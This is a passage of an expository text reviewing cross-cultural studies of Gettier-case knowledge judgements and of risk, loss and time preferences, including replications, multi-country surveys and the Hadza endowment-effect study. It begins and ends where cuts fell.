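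Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, put the car story at the end of a long online questionnaire for Canadian students. Students could answer that Bob knows, that he doesn't know, or that the story was unclear. Those who answered that he knows then had to say whether he really knows or only feels as if he does. By this stricter measure, 32% of white students, 29% of East Asians and 43% of South Asians attributed knowledge to Bob, and the differences were not significant.

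The follow-up question gives people a second chance to deny knowledge but not to attribute it. If we count only their first answers, 57% of white students, 52% of East Asians and 60% of South Asians said that Bob knows. The follow-up question therefore changed the majority verdict in every group, but with or without it, the white and East Asian students gave similar answers.

| Study | Western or white | East Asian | South Asian |
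|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues, Rutgers | 26% of 66 | 57% of 23 | 61% of 23 |
| Seyedsayamdost, London classes | 15% of 79 | 27% of 41 | 15% of 34 |
| Seyedsayamdost, online panel | 23% of 75 | 22% of 36 | too few |
| Seyedsayamdost, Harvard website | 17% of 193 | too few | 47% of 15 |
| Kim and Yuan, Yale | 14% of 58 | 15% of 82 | not reported |
| Nagel and colleagues, Canada | 32% of 63 | 29% of 21 | 43% of 42 |

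*Percentages saying that Bob knows (the stricter measure for Canada).*

### The other stories and the comparison by education

Seyedsayamdost also tested the rewired-brain story, in a laboratory and on the online panel, and found no significant difference between East Asians and Westerners. In the laboratory, 16% of 31 East Asians and 24% of 29 Westerners said that Charles knows the temperature. The gap was in the same direction as the original but smaller. South Asians and Westerners answered the nicotine story similarly (12% and 14%). Too few South Asians read the zebra story for a comparison.

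Seyedsayamdost ran two online surveys, with 107 and 134 people, to compare answers by education. In the 2001 survey, half the people without college had said that Jim knows about nicotine, compared with 17% of those with college. The new figures were 18% and 16% in one survey, and 22% and 16% in the other. The differences in the zebra case were also small.

The first of these surveys produced a new difference on the car story. Among people without college, 45% said that Bob knows, compared with 21% of the rest (*p* = .014). Seyedsayamdost changed the order of the stories for the second survey, and the difference reversed, with figures of 24% and 36% respectively. Someone who had run only the first survey could have reported that social class affects Gettier intuitions.

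### What the replications can rule out

Seyedsayamdost calculated that the main samples for the car story had statistical power of about 83% to 93%, and that those for the comparison by education on the nicotine story had 94% and 97%. Power was much lower for the tests of the rewired brain story (42% and 60%) and the South Asian test of the nicotine story (42%), so the results of these tests are poor evidence that the groups agree.

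All these calculations assume the true difference was as large as the 2001 survey found. A survey that small probably exaggerated the difference, so the real power was probably lower. Kim and Yuan would almost certainly have detected a gap of 31 points, but had only about an even chance of detecting one of 15.

When the Yale results are combined with those from Seyedsayamdost's London classes and online panel, 31 of 159 East Asians (19%) and 37 of 212 Westerners (17%) said that Bob knows. A true difference of more than about ten points among such people is unlikely. The original East Asian result was probably a fluke, or at least a large exaggeration.

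The evidence about South Asians is less clear. They attributed knowledge more often than Westerners on the Harvard website and in Canada, but not in London. If we combine the three comparisons and allow each sample its own overall rate, South Asians' odds of saying that Bob knows were about 1.8 times those of Westerners, which is borderline significant. Most of this difference comes from the 15 people on the Harvard website, and without them it is far from significant. However, nobody has tested enough South Asians on the car story to rule out a moderate difference.

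In *A conspicuous art* (2013), Turri tested people living in India with a different Gettier case. Robert believes there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library because he has what he takes to be one on display. The coin is a forgery from a dealer who cheated him, but long ago a carpenter dropped a real one into the mortar of the library fireplace. People read the story in three parts and said after each part whether there was such a coin in the library. Only 15% of 27 people thought Robert really knows there is one.

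Turri had excluded another 54 people for failing these comprehension questions. Including them raises the figure to 33%, still well below the 61% in the 2001 survey. The test was in English, but fewer than half of the 27 listed English as a native language, so some of those who failed may have had trouble reading the story. Later experiments also leave some room for a difference, because Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, found that some of their results differed between the two countries.

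Turri's experiments also show how much the way a story is told affects judgements about knowledge. In one, Katie leaves a pen on her table and goes to take a shower. A burglar steals it, but another burglar leaves an identical pen behind. When Americans read this all at once, 57% said Katie knows there is a pen on the table. When others read the story in three parts, with her husband leaving the second pen, only 24% did. This 33-point difference is slightly larger than the original gap between Western and East Asian students.

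Nearly all participants in these replications answered in English, and most were students at British or North American universities. Nagel and colleagues warn that some of their minority participants were probably the children or grandchildren of immigrants, who would be expected to think more like the majority. Kim and Yuan checked for this by comparing East Asians whose first language was English with those who had grown up speaking another language. About 85% of each group denied that Bob knows. This is some evidence against the worry, although the second group had also been admitted to Yale.

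The original survey has the same limit because it also tested students in New Jersey. The replications are therefore a fair test of that survey, but a much weaker test of the idea that peoples have different standards of knowledge. Testing that idea requires asking people in other countries in their own languages, as researchers have since done.

### How often experimental philosophy replicates

Although experimental philosophy's most famous survey failed to replicate, about 70% of studies did in a broader test of the field. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) organised 20 teams in eight countries to repeat a representative sample of 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. Daily Nous' *Experimental Philosophy and the Replication Crisis* contrasts the 70% rate with around 35% in a similar project on psychology.

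But few of the 40 studies compared groups of people. In most, the researchers changed the content of a story and looked at how the answers changed, much as Turri did with Katie's pen. According to the investigators, quoted in Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, studies of this kind replicate very well, while those about differences between individuals often fail. One reader called that analysis misleading. Kim and Yuan had found a similar pattern in a 2014 list of replications. By their count, 85% of the studies claiming a difference between demographic groups failed to replicate, compared with 14% of the rest. But researchers may be more likely to repeat a surprising result, so the studies on such a list may not be typical.

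The overall rate of 70% is therefore a poor guide to whether a reported cultural difference is real. Cova and colleagues also warn against taking failed replications as proof that groups are alike. Three of the demographic results in their sample failed to replicate, but in one of these the original study had found no difference and the replication found one. Their project also failed to replicate a 2004 survey by Edouard Machery and others, which had reported a cultural difference in judgements about what names refer to. Other researchers have replicated that survey several times.

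## Judgements about knowledge across many countries and languages

The students who agreed about Bob and his friend's car may have done so because of their schooling or the English word "know". Later researchers gave similar stories to people in their home countries, in their own languages.

### Four countries and two questions

In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) gave people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States two Gettier cases to read in Portuguese, Bengali, Japanese or English. Stich had co-written the 2001 survey, so the team had no obvious reason to hope for agreement.

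In the hospital story, Paul's wife Mary is hours late home from work. He phones a hospital, hears that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul is right that his wife is in hospital, but only by luck. In the holiday story, Luke thinks a colleague has been to Las Vegas because one of them, Victor, showed him photographs of the trip. Victor faked the photographs, but another colleague, Monica, went there in secret. Participants also read a clear case of knowledge, in which Albert looks at a red table in good light, and a case of false belief, in which Emma takes a fake diamond for a real one.

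Each person answered two questions about knowledge. In the plain question, the choices were that Paul knows or that he doesn't know. In the contrast question, which came later, the choices were that he knows, or that he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know. The team added the contrast question because people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain", as in "I just knew I'd win, and then I lost".

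| Country | People | Hospital, plain question | Hospital, contrast question | Holiday, plain question | Holiday, contrast question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 37 | 86% | 95% | 54% | 65% |
| India | 40 | 38% | 88% | 33% | 68% |
| Japan | 104 | 79% | 91% | 64% | 82% |
| United States | 64 | 70% | 86% | 61% | 75% |

*Percentages denying knowledge, worked back from the published test statistics.*

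On the contrast question, most people in every country denied knowledge in both stories, and the countries did not differ significantly. The biggest gap in those columns is between the two stories in Brazil. On the plain question, most Bengali speakers said that Paul and Luke know, unlike the other groups.

The groups were too small to show precisely how closely they agreed on the contrast question. On the holiday story, Indian participants denied knowledge 14 percentage points less often than Japanese participants, but the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 30 points.

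### The Bengali word for "know"

Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali result comes from the word *jáná*, the usual translation of "know". Bengali speakers do not always distinguish knowing from believing when they use it, so someone who applies it to Paul may mean little more than that he believes his wife is in hospital. The contrast question requires respondents to distinguish the two, and most Bengali speakers then deny that Paul knows.

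The story about Emma offers a check on this explanation. If people use *jáná* loosely, some of them should apply it even to someone who is plainly wrong. On the plain question, 12 of the 40 Bengali speakers (30%) said that Emma knows about her fake diamond, compared with 12% of the Japanese, 8% of the Americans and none of the Brazilians. On the hospital story, the share who said that Paul knows was 33 percentage points higher among Bengali speakers than among Americans. Subtracting each group's share for Emma from its share for Paul reduces the gap to about 11 points. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that loose use of the word explains a good part of the difference.

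Yoruba has the opposite problem. If Hallen and Sodipo are right, *mo* is narrower than "know", while *jáná* is wider. Differences in answers to a directly translated question may therefore reflect the words as well as people's judgements. But explaining a difference by vocabulary, like other explanations based on how participants interpret the question, is too easy unless it predicts which new wording will remove the difference.

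### Do the exclusions and the contrast question favour agreement?

The team collected answers from 521 people but analysed only 245. They excluded 112 people for failed comprehension questions and similar problems, and another 164 for judging at least one of the characters' beliefs unjustified. This second rule makes sense because a Gettier case requires a justified belief. A reader who says Paul lacks knowledge because he should have asked for a date of birth is not responding to the role of luck in the case.

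However, the rule removed about half of the Indian and Japanese participants who had passed the other checks, but only about a fifth of the Americans and Brazilians. That could itself reflect different standards of justification. It could also reflect recruitment, since the Americans were paid online workers and the others were volunteers who filled in paper forms. When Machery and colleagues included everyone, the pattern stayed the same, though the difference between countries on the contrast question for the holiday story came close to significance (*p* = .06). So the exclusions did not create the agreement, but they may have made it look slightly stronger.

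The contrast question is the more serious worry. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had objected that the follow-up question in Nagel's Canadian study pushed people towards denying knowledge. In the four-country study, everyone answered the contrast question, not only those who had attributed knowledge. The question also didn't make people deny knowledge indiscriminately, since at most 10% of any group denied that Albert knows the table is red.

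Still, besides clarifying a word, it describes Paul's exact predicament and may alert readers who had not noticed it. In that respect it works like the hints in reasoning experiments. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, agreement after a hint is evidence that people everywhere have the same tool, but not that they all use it equally readily.

### From South America to Asia

The same team soon thought it might have been premature to generalise from four large industrial societies. For *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues presented the hospital story in 17 languages at 24 sites in 23 countries, counting Hong Kong as a country. They collected answers from 2,838 people and analysed 2,230, many of whom were not students.

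At 23 of the 24 sites, about 70% to 90% of people denied that Paul knows when asked the contrast question. These included a site in Colombia where the researchers read the story aloud to members of the Nasa people, who do not live in an industrial society. About three quarters of them denied that Paul knows. The exception was a group of Bedouins in Israel, who were more inclined to say that he does. But there were only 21 of them, and Machery and colleagues advise repeating the test before drawing conclusions.

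The plain question produced no such agreement. At six sites (Brazil, Britain, China, Portugal, South Korea and the United States), a clear majority said that Paul does not know. At five (France, Iran, Italy, Lebanon and the Bedouin site), a clear majority said that he does. At the other 13, answers were too evenly divided to tell which view the majority held.

This pattern fits badly with the old contrast between East and West. The Chinese and South Koreans answered much like the British, and the French and Italians like the Iranians. The pattern also shows that *jáná* cannot fully explain the differences. Bengali speakers split about evenly this time, while most French and Italian participants said that Paul knows, though nobody has suggested that their languages blur the distinction between knowing and believing. Most of the Lebanese participants disagreed with the British and the Americans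 even though they took the survey in English.

The differences between sites may be due as much to sampling as to culture. Some participants were students and others were not, some were paid, and some read the story on paper and others on a screen. Answers also varied between studies in the same country. In Japan, 79% of participants in the earlier study denied that Paul knew when asked the plain question, but participants in the larger study were split roughly in half.

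The choice of story may have contributed to the agreement on the contrast question. In the four-country study, people in every country denied knowledge more often on the hospital story than on the holiday story. If the team had used the holiday story around the world instead, the majorities would probably have been smaller and might have disappeared at some sites.

### More reflective people deny knowledge more often

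The larger study also included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. People who solved all three were more likely to deny that Paul knows than people who solved none. On the contrast question, their odds of denying it (the share who denied it divided by the share who didn't) were 2.7 times as high. If 70% of those who solved no puzzles denied knowledge, about 86% of those who solved all three would.

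Machery and colleagues conclude that people who say Paul knows are making a performance error. They compare it to the sentence "The old man the boat", which sounds ungrammatical until the reader sees that "man" is the verb. In the same way, Paul seems to know at first glance, but careful readers see that he doesn't. If this is right, people who disagree about Paul may still share a competence and differ in how closely they read the case.

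The argument resembles Stanovich and West's understanding/acceptance principle and has the same weakness, which is that people who do well on puzzles may simply read a question as its author intended. The personality results make the inference look weaker still, because conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knows. In the team's illustration, if 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, only about 60% of the most conscientious would. If the habits of reflective people show which answer is correct, it is not clear why the habits of conscientious people shouldn't count as evidence for the opposite answer. The team admits that it cannot explain the link with personality. Earlier studies, including one that used a story about a clock, had found no effect of reflection on such judgements.

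Men's and women's answers did not differ in a sample of more than 2,000 people. By a rough statistical measure, age, personality, reflection and site together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in answers to the plain question and about 17% for the contrast question. Most of the disagreement about Paul was therefore between people who were similar in these respects.

### Lucky beliefs against ordinary ones

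None of this shows how much the luck itself matters. To measure that, researchers have to compare Paul with a man who is just like him except that his wife really is in the hospital he phoned. The clear case in the four-country study was about a red table and differed from the hospital story in almost every respect. The larger study didn't include a clear case.

Braeden Hall and colleagues made the closer comparison in 2024, in a replication report for the Association for Psychological Science. They based it on a 2015 experiment by John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw, which had found no significant difference in how often people counted lucky and ordinary true beliefs as knowledge. The new study used three stories, in which an ecologist named Darrel identifies a squirrel, Gerald identifies a building, and Emma identifies a diamond. Each story had an ordinary version, one in which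 the character happens to pick the only genuine object among convincing fakes, and one in which the character picks a fake. Participants read all three stories, each in a different version, and said whether the character knows or only believes.

| Story | Ordinary true belief | Lucky true belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel and the squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald and the building | 63% | 50% | 20% |
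| Emma and the diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

*Percentages attributing knowledge.*

The main analysis covered 4,724 people in 19 countries and territories. They attributed knowledge 57% of the time for ordinary true beliefs and 43% of the time for lucky ones, or about a third more often for ordinary ones. The odds of attributing knowledge, as distinct from the rate, were 1.86 times as high for ordinary true beliefs.

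Luck changed how often people attributed knowledge by 11 to 17 points in each story, but the choice of story made a bigger difference. People credited Darrel with knowledge when he was lucky far more often than they credited Emma when she was not. Darrel was an expert, while readers of every version of Emma's story learned that she could not tell a diamond from a fake. Her inability may also explain some of the scepticism about clear cases, since about half of the denials concerned her. Overall, 43% of people denied knowledge even when the belief was ordinary and true, but the figure was 65% for Emma and 29% for Darrel, so the overall result does not show that two in five people reject everyday knowledge.

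If many people say that characters who were not lucky at all lack knowledge, some of those who say that Paul lacks knowledge in the hospital story might say the same if his wife were in the hospital he phoned, because he had only a name to go on.

Buckwalter and Friedman objected to how Hall and colleagues presented their findings. They argued that the new results were basically the same as the old ones, so the replication had succeeded, and that Hall and colleagues were wrong to infer that people generally refuse to count lucky beliefs as knowledge. They recommended studying particular kinds of luck instead. Members of Hall's team replied that the original experiment was too small to establish anything. Its odds ratio was 2.00, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.77 to 5.21, a range that includes no effect and a reversed effect. They added that their report had described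 the effect as small, and that an effect has to be established before anyone tries to explain it.

Buckwalter and Friedman are right that the two experiments found effects of about the same size. But the 2015 experiment led to the conclusion that this kind of luck makes no significant difference, and the larger sample shows that it does. Both sides can accept that most people who say that someone knows in the ordinary case would say the same in the lucky one.

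### How much the regions differed

In Hall's study, participants' overall readiness to attribute knowledge hardly varied between sites. The statistical models allowed each site its own average, and the estimated variation between those averages was close to zero. However, the models treated the effect of luck as the same at every site, so they do not test whether luck matters more in some places than in others.

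The sample was also less varied than one might expect from 19 countries and territories. About a third of the participants were in the United States and a sixth in Germany, and most of the rest were elsewhere in Europe or in Canada and Australia. Taiwan and Singapore together supplied about 3%. The study had no sites in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Nearly half of the 9,440 people who finished the survey were excluded, mostly because they had failed at least one comprehension question. The study is good evidence that students in Western countries judge these stories alike, but it provides little evidence about how people in Kolkata or Beijing judge them.

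### Odd patterns in Korea, Taiwan and China

In *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution*, Kim and Yuan, who had repeated the car story at Yale, tested whether three surprising patterns found among English speakers also appear in Korean and Chinese. Agreement on several odd patterns across unrelated languages is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared majority on one story.

In one story, Abigail looks at a stranger's lottery ticket and correctly says that it will lose. In another, she looks at a striped animal and correctly says that it is a zebra, although her son suggests that it might be a painted mule. Only 11% of English speakers had earlier said that she knows the ticket is a loser, but more than 70% had said that she knows the animal is a zebra. This is puzzling if knowledge is a matter of probability, because a ticket in a big lottery is almost certain to lose.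 The same contrast appeared among 210 Koreans and 78 Taiwanese. On a scale from −7 (confidently denying that she knows) to 7 (confidently saying that she knows), the lottery story averaged below −4 in both places, while versions of the zebra story averaged between about 0 and 2.4.

Whether an outcome is harmful can also affect whether people say that someone knew it would happen. In one story, Sam keeps pumping water to some farms after a radio report that a chemical in it may kill the crops. The crops do die, but from a fungus in his pump. English speakers were more willing to say that Sam knew the crops would die than to say, in a matching story, that he knew they would thrive. Koreans showed this effect in all three stories that Kim and Yuan used. In mainland China, the effect was clear in a story about a mayor, too small to be significant in the story about Sam, and absent when the question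 was about what the mayor's secretary knew. It did appear there in two new stories about bystanders, so Kim and Yuan think the Chinese participants had particular ideas about mayors and secretaries.

The third pattern is knowledge without belief. In one story, Kate has learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics in the exam, thinks she is guessing and writes the right year. In another, Juliet accepts the evidence that athletes are as able as her other students but goes on treating them as slow. In a third, Jamie has just watched a film about aliens that live in taps, and screams when a friend turns on a tap. Some participants judged whether the character knows the relevant fact, and others judged whether she believes it.

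| Character | English speakers: knows, believes | Koreans: knows, believes | Chinese: knows, believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 87%, 37% | 65%, 15% | 79%, 45% |
| Juliet | 63%, 23% | 80%, 36% | 64%, 30% |
| Jamie | 83%, 30% | 50%, 35% | 76%, 31% |

For every group and case, more people chose knowledge than belief, although the gap for Jamie among Koreans was not significant. These results are harder to explain away than a single shared majority. They also count against the idea that everyone's concept of knowledge is justified true belief with something added, since many people in all three groups were apparently willing to say that someone knew something without believing it.

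### Where judgements still vary

Small changes of wording can affect answers as much as nationality does. When Kim and Yuan first asked Chinese participants about the mayor's secretary, the average answer leaned slightly towards knowledge. They then gave the secretary a Chinese name and used the question to remind participants what he had overheard. The average fell by about three points on the 14-point scale, as large a change as the biggest effect of harm in their Chinese data. Anyone comparing two countries with imperfectly matched translations could easily mistake such a shift for a cultural difference.

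There is also some evidence of differences between nations besides the mixed results of Gonnerman and colleagues. In a manuscript that Machery and colleagues cite, John Waterman, Chad Gonnerman and Joshua Alexander report that Indians were less likely than Americans or Chinese to attribute knowledge when a story drew attention to a mere possibility that would make the belief false. The painted mule is such a possibility, but in the 2001 survey South Asians were *more* willing than Westerners to say that the man at the zoo knows he is looking at a zebra. These opposite results may mean that the differences depend on details of the stories, or that some of the differences are not real.

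### What core folk epistemology claims

Machery and colleagues propose that the agreement reflects a core folk epistemology, which they think may be innate. On this hypothesis, people in every culture have a concept that requires more than justified true belief, and in most cultures the word that translates "know" expresses it.

This claim is weaker than it may appear, because cultures could agree that knowledge requires more than justified true belief and still disagree about what else it requires. Each would then deny knowledge in some Gettier cases, but not in the same ones. Groups within a culture could also disagree, and Starmans and Friedman found marked differences between philosophers and academics in other subjects. The hypothesis is also compatible with people differing in how readily they apply the shared concept, and the answers to the plain question suggest that they do.

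Agreement alone also cannot show that the core is innate. The philosopher Edward Craig argued that the concept of knowledge exists to pick out good informants. Every society needs to know whom to ask about floods or poisonous berries, so each could have arrived at a similar concept by trial and error. Kim and Yuan argue against the innate version that the simple ability to track what others have seen would not lead anyone to say that Sam knew more when the crops died than when they thrived. The concept might still develop similarly everywhere at a later stage, but something other than the inborn part would have to explain why.

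So many participants denied knowledge even in the clear cases that Hall and colleagues doubt the core is universal. This objection seems weak, because people who share a concept can still disagree about whether it applies to a particular character. About half of the denials were about Emma, and it is debatable whether a woman who cannot recognise a diamond knows that she has one.

### Stability or difference?

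The philosopher Joshua Knobe has argued that judgements about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across groups. Stich and Machery disagree, and they list many studies that report differences. Each side can cite many experiments, partly because Knobe emphasises patterns discovered in one population that turn up again in another, while Stich and Machery emphasise differences between two populations' answers, and a single experiment can show both.

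| Result | Does the pattern recur? | Are the rates alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul, contrast question, 24 sites | Yes, at 23 sites most people deny knowledge | No, 11 countries deny it significantly more than France |
| Paul, plain question, 24 sites | No, clear majorities take opposite sides | No |
| Kate, Korea and China | Yes, more people say she knows than that she believes | Not for belief (15% and 45%) |
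| Lucky and ordinary beliefs, 19 countries and territories | Yes in the whole sample | Nearly, between sites |

Counting how often a pattern recurs across countries makes stability easy to find. If luck lowered the share of participants who attributed knowledge from 90% to 60% in one country and from 40% to 30% in another, the pattern would recur even though the two countries disagreed about most of the cases. Counting significant differences can instead exaggerate variation, because with enough participants even a three-point gap will be statistically significant.

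The length of either list is also a poor guide, since neither is a random sample of possible experiments. A surprising difference is easier to publish than an expected similarity, and the 2001 survey would once have ranked near the top of any list of differences. A list of stable patterns will include studies with only 20 or 40 people in a group, which would have missed all but the largest differences. Some differences have appeared again in repeat studies, most notably the one about what names refer to.

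Which count matters depends on what someone wants to know. A philosopher who asks whether Gettier's objection works in Bengali needs to know how most Bengali speakers judge once they understand the question. On the evidence so far, they judge as English speakers do. Someone who wants to predict what a particular person in Kolkata will say about Paul needs the rates, which depend on how the question is asked.

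## Errors and consistency in choices about money, risk and time across populations

An observer who infers what people want from their choices needs to know whether people everywhere make the same errors. As with judgements about knowledge, a pattern can appear in every population but be stronger in some than in others. Suppose people in Oslo treat a 10% chance as if it were 15%, while people in Lima treat it as if it were 30%. An observer who applies the Oslo measurement everywhere will misjudge what people in Lima want.

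### Choices between gambles

According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have. Losses matter more to them than equal gains (loss aversion), and they give small probabilities too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky's participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and at most 141 answered any one question.

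For *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Much of the evidence comes from 13 contrasts, pairs of questions in which a difference between the answers reveals a particular bias. Ten replicated in every country, including all the tests of the certainty effect, the special appeal of a guaranteed result that leads people to choose as Allais did. The other three all concerned the reflection effect, the tendency to play safe with gains but gamble to avoid losses, and one of them replicated in only 16% of the countries.

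Most of these biases therefore exist in every sample, but their strength varies. Countries differed on every question by more than sampling error would explain, although the size of the certainty effect did not vary significantly in two of its three contrasts. About 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than the original effects.

Individuals also varied within each country. Of the choices, 47% could be explained only by prospect theory, and the most common number of these per person was five out of a possible 13. Two thirds of the participants had been to university, 14 of the 19 countries were European, and none was in Africa or South Asia.

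A wider comparison, l’Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, covers 2,939 students in 30 countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Cambodia and Nicaragua. The students played for real money, adjusted for local prices. They chose between a gamble, such as a 1-in-8 chance of €20, and a series of sure amounts. The amount at which a student switched from the gamble to the sure payment shows what the gamble was worth to that student. From these amounts, l’Haridon and Vieider estimated the weight *w* that people give to a probability *p*:

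*w*(*p*) = exp(−β(−ln *p*)^α)

If α and β are both 1, people weight probabilities correctly. The lower α is, the less people respond to differences between middling probabilities. For gains, the estimates for all countries together were α = 0.60 and β = 0.91. With these values, people treat a 1-in-8 chance as about 24%, so a student would value that chance of winning €20 at about €4.90, although it pays €2.50 on average. They treat a 7-in-8 chance as about 76%, so the student would value that chance of winning €20 at €15.30, although it pays €17.50 on average.

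Every country showed this pattern, with α below 0.9 for gains, and every country showed loss aversion. But the model implies that about 18% of the students did not show the pattern for gains, because their α was 1 or more. The strength of the biases also differed between countries. American students weighted a loss about 1.6 times as much as an equal gain, while Cambodian students weighted it about 2.5 times as much, according to l'Haridon and Vieider's estimates for separate countries.

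Students in poorer countries were on average more loss averse, but also more willing to gamble when they could only gain or only lose. Their willingness to gamble is surprising because richer people usually take more risks than poorer people in the same country. 190researchblog's *The Cultural Geography of Choice* describes the same reversal in a summary of newer work on differences between countries. The reversal is unlikely to arise mainly because students in poor countries come from unusually rich families, since a representative sample of rural Ethiopians answered much like Ethiopian students.

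Culture, at least as economists usually measure it, did not explain the differences well either. Hofstede's scales, which score countries on traits such as individualism, explained almost none of the variation between countries, while income per head and a few other indicators, such as inequality, explained roughly 40% to 70%. Economic circumstances are therefore a more promising explanation, but richer countries also have more schooling, and a correlation across 30 countries cannot separate the two.

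All these experiments describe the options to people in words and numbers. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, conclude that culture affects such choices more than it affects choices learned from experience. If so, surveys may exaggerate how differently people choose between risks they know well.

### Choices between now and later

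Someone who prefers $500 today to $550 in a year is impatient but not necessarily mistaken, because no normative model specifies how much a person should care about next year. Most large surveys of patience therefore measure a preference rather than a bias.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest of these studies, the Global Preference Survey, which covers 80,000 people in representative samples from 76 countries. Each person made five hypothetical choices between money today and a larger sum in 12 months, with each offer depending on the previous answer. People also rated their willingness to wait. The researchers had selected these questions because answers to them predicted how people chose in paid experiments.

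Average patience in the United States, Canada and Australia was more than 0.9 standard deviations above the South American average, and 83% of all comparisons between two countries were significant at the 1% level. With about 1,000 people per country, even small differences are significant. Differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in patience and 9% in risk taking.

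Measurement error inflates the variation within countries, as it does in tests of bias. Falk and colleagues consider a correlation of .5 to .6 between people's answers on two occasions typical for such questions. If that holds here, correcting for the error raises the share of variation in patience that lies between countries to about 22% to 27%. Most of the variation would still be between people in the same country.

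Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, looked for errors as well as impatience. In 61 countries, 13,629 people chose between imaginary sums based on local incomes. For Americans, the first choice was between $500 now and $550 in a year. Later questions tested for patterns that do not fit a steady rate of impatience, including:

- present bias: taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but preferring $550 in two years to $500 in one
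- gain–loss asymmetry: taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but also choosing to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year
- the magnitude effect: becoming more patient when both sums are ten times as large

A person with present bias makes plans that she will later want to change. After a year, the choice between one year and two becomes a choice between now and a year from now, and she will want the $500. The gym members who overestimated their future visits may have had the same problem.

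All the patterns appeared in all 61 countries. Ruggeri and colleagues call them "globalizable" but not universal, because many people do not show them. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common of the four main patterns, shown by 40% of participants, and the magnitude effect was the least common, at 14%. Just over half showed at least one of the four, but only 2% showed all of them. For the rarer patterns, appearing in every country is a weak test, since people who answer carelessly will sometimes produce them by accident. Differences between countries accounted for 2–8% of the variation in who showed each pattern.

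| Pattern | Found in every country studied? | Equally strong everywhere? | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect, 19 countries | Yes | Nearly | Not reported |
| Reflection effect, 19 countries | No | No | Not reported |
| Low sensitivity to probability, 30 countries | Yes | No | Over 30% |
| Loss aversion, 30 countries | Yes | No | About 30% |
| Present bias, 61 countries | Yes | No | 8% |
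| Magnitude effect, 61 countries | Yes | No | 2% |
| Impatience score, 61 countries | Yes | No | At most 20% |
| Patience, 76 countries | Not a bias | No | 13.5% |

The figures of about 30% for variation between countries may be high partly because l'Haridon and Vieider tested only students, who probably differ less from one another than people in a country's whole population do. Their model also estimates noise separately, so less noise is counted as variation between people. Even so, at least two thirds of the variation in these biases was within countries.

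### The Hadza and the value of what one holds

Nearly everyone in these studies buys and sells things regularly. The Hadza of northern Tanzania live by hunting and gathering, share most of their food and own little more than they can carry. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested whether the Hadza show the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it.

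In the classic experiment on the endowment effect, people received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could exchange it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, whichever it was. When other people could choose between the two, about half took each item. If experimenters hand out the items at random, about half the people should receive the one they like less, so about half should trade. A lower rate of trading suggests an endowment effect.

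Apicella and colleagues studied 91 Hadza adults in eight camps around Lake Eyasi. Some camps were near the village of Mangola, where 10 to 20 cars of tourists arrived each week in the high season. The Hadza there sold bows and arrows to visitors and bought food in the village. The other camps were so hard to reach that tourists rarely came. On the last day of her stay in each camp, when visitors customarily give presents, Apicella offered people, one at a time, a packet of biscuits and then a lighter. They could swap each item for a slightly different one.

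People in the isolated camps traded 53% of the time, close to the expected half, while those near Mangola traded only 25%. The endowment effect was therefore present near Mangola but apparently absent in the isolated camps, although both groups belong to the same people. The result was similar for biscuits and lighters. Some participants did not hold their item until they had chosen, and they saw a coin toss decide which item was theirs, so they had no reason to think the experimenter had picked the better one for them.

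With only 45 people in the isolated group, the true rate of trading could be as low as about 40%, which would be a weak endowment effect. The researchers also did not assign people to camps, so different kinds of people could have ended up in the two areas. They checked for this and for effects of familiarity with the items, and thought neither was likely to explain the result.

The finding does not show that markets cause the endowment effect, because the Hadza near Mangola had also seen new goods and watched Westerners deal with one another. Apicella and colleagues warn that they cannot separate these influences. Nicholas Christakis, one of the researchers, suggested to the Yale Daily News that trading may make people suspect that anyone who wants to buy their property is offering too little. Apicella suggested that the effect might be part of human nature and that the sharing norms of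 the isolated camps suppress it.

Market experience can also weaken the endowment effect. The economist John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports cards did not show it. If both results are right, people with almost no market experience and people with a great deal of it trade freely, while those in between hold on to what they have.

Economists usually explain the endowment effect by loss aversion, since giving up a lighter feels like a loss. Yet l'Haridon and Vieider found loss aversion in all 30 countries they studied. Their participants were all university students, so the results do not conflict. But the results show that it is risky to call a bias universal after testing only people who use money every day.

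### Do a person's choices fit together?

Another kind of test checks only whether people's choices are consistent, without assuming anything about what they want. Suppose a shopper buys fruit in two different weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Bundle A: 8 apples, 2 pears | Bundle B: 2 apples, 8 pears | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €2 | €1 | €18 | €12 | A |
| Week 2 | €1 | €2 | €12 | €18 | B |

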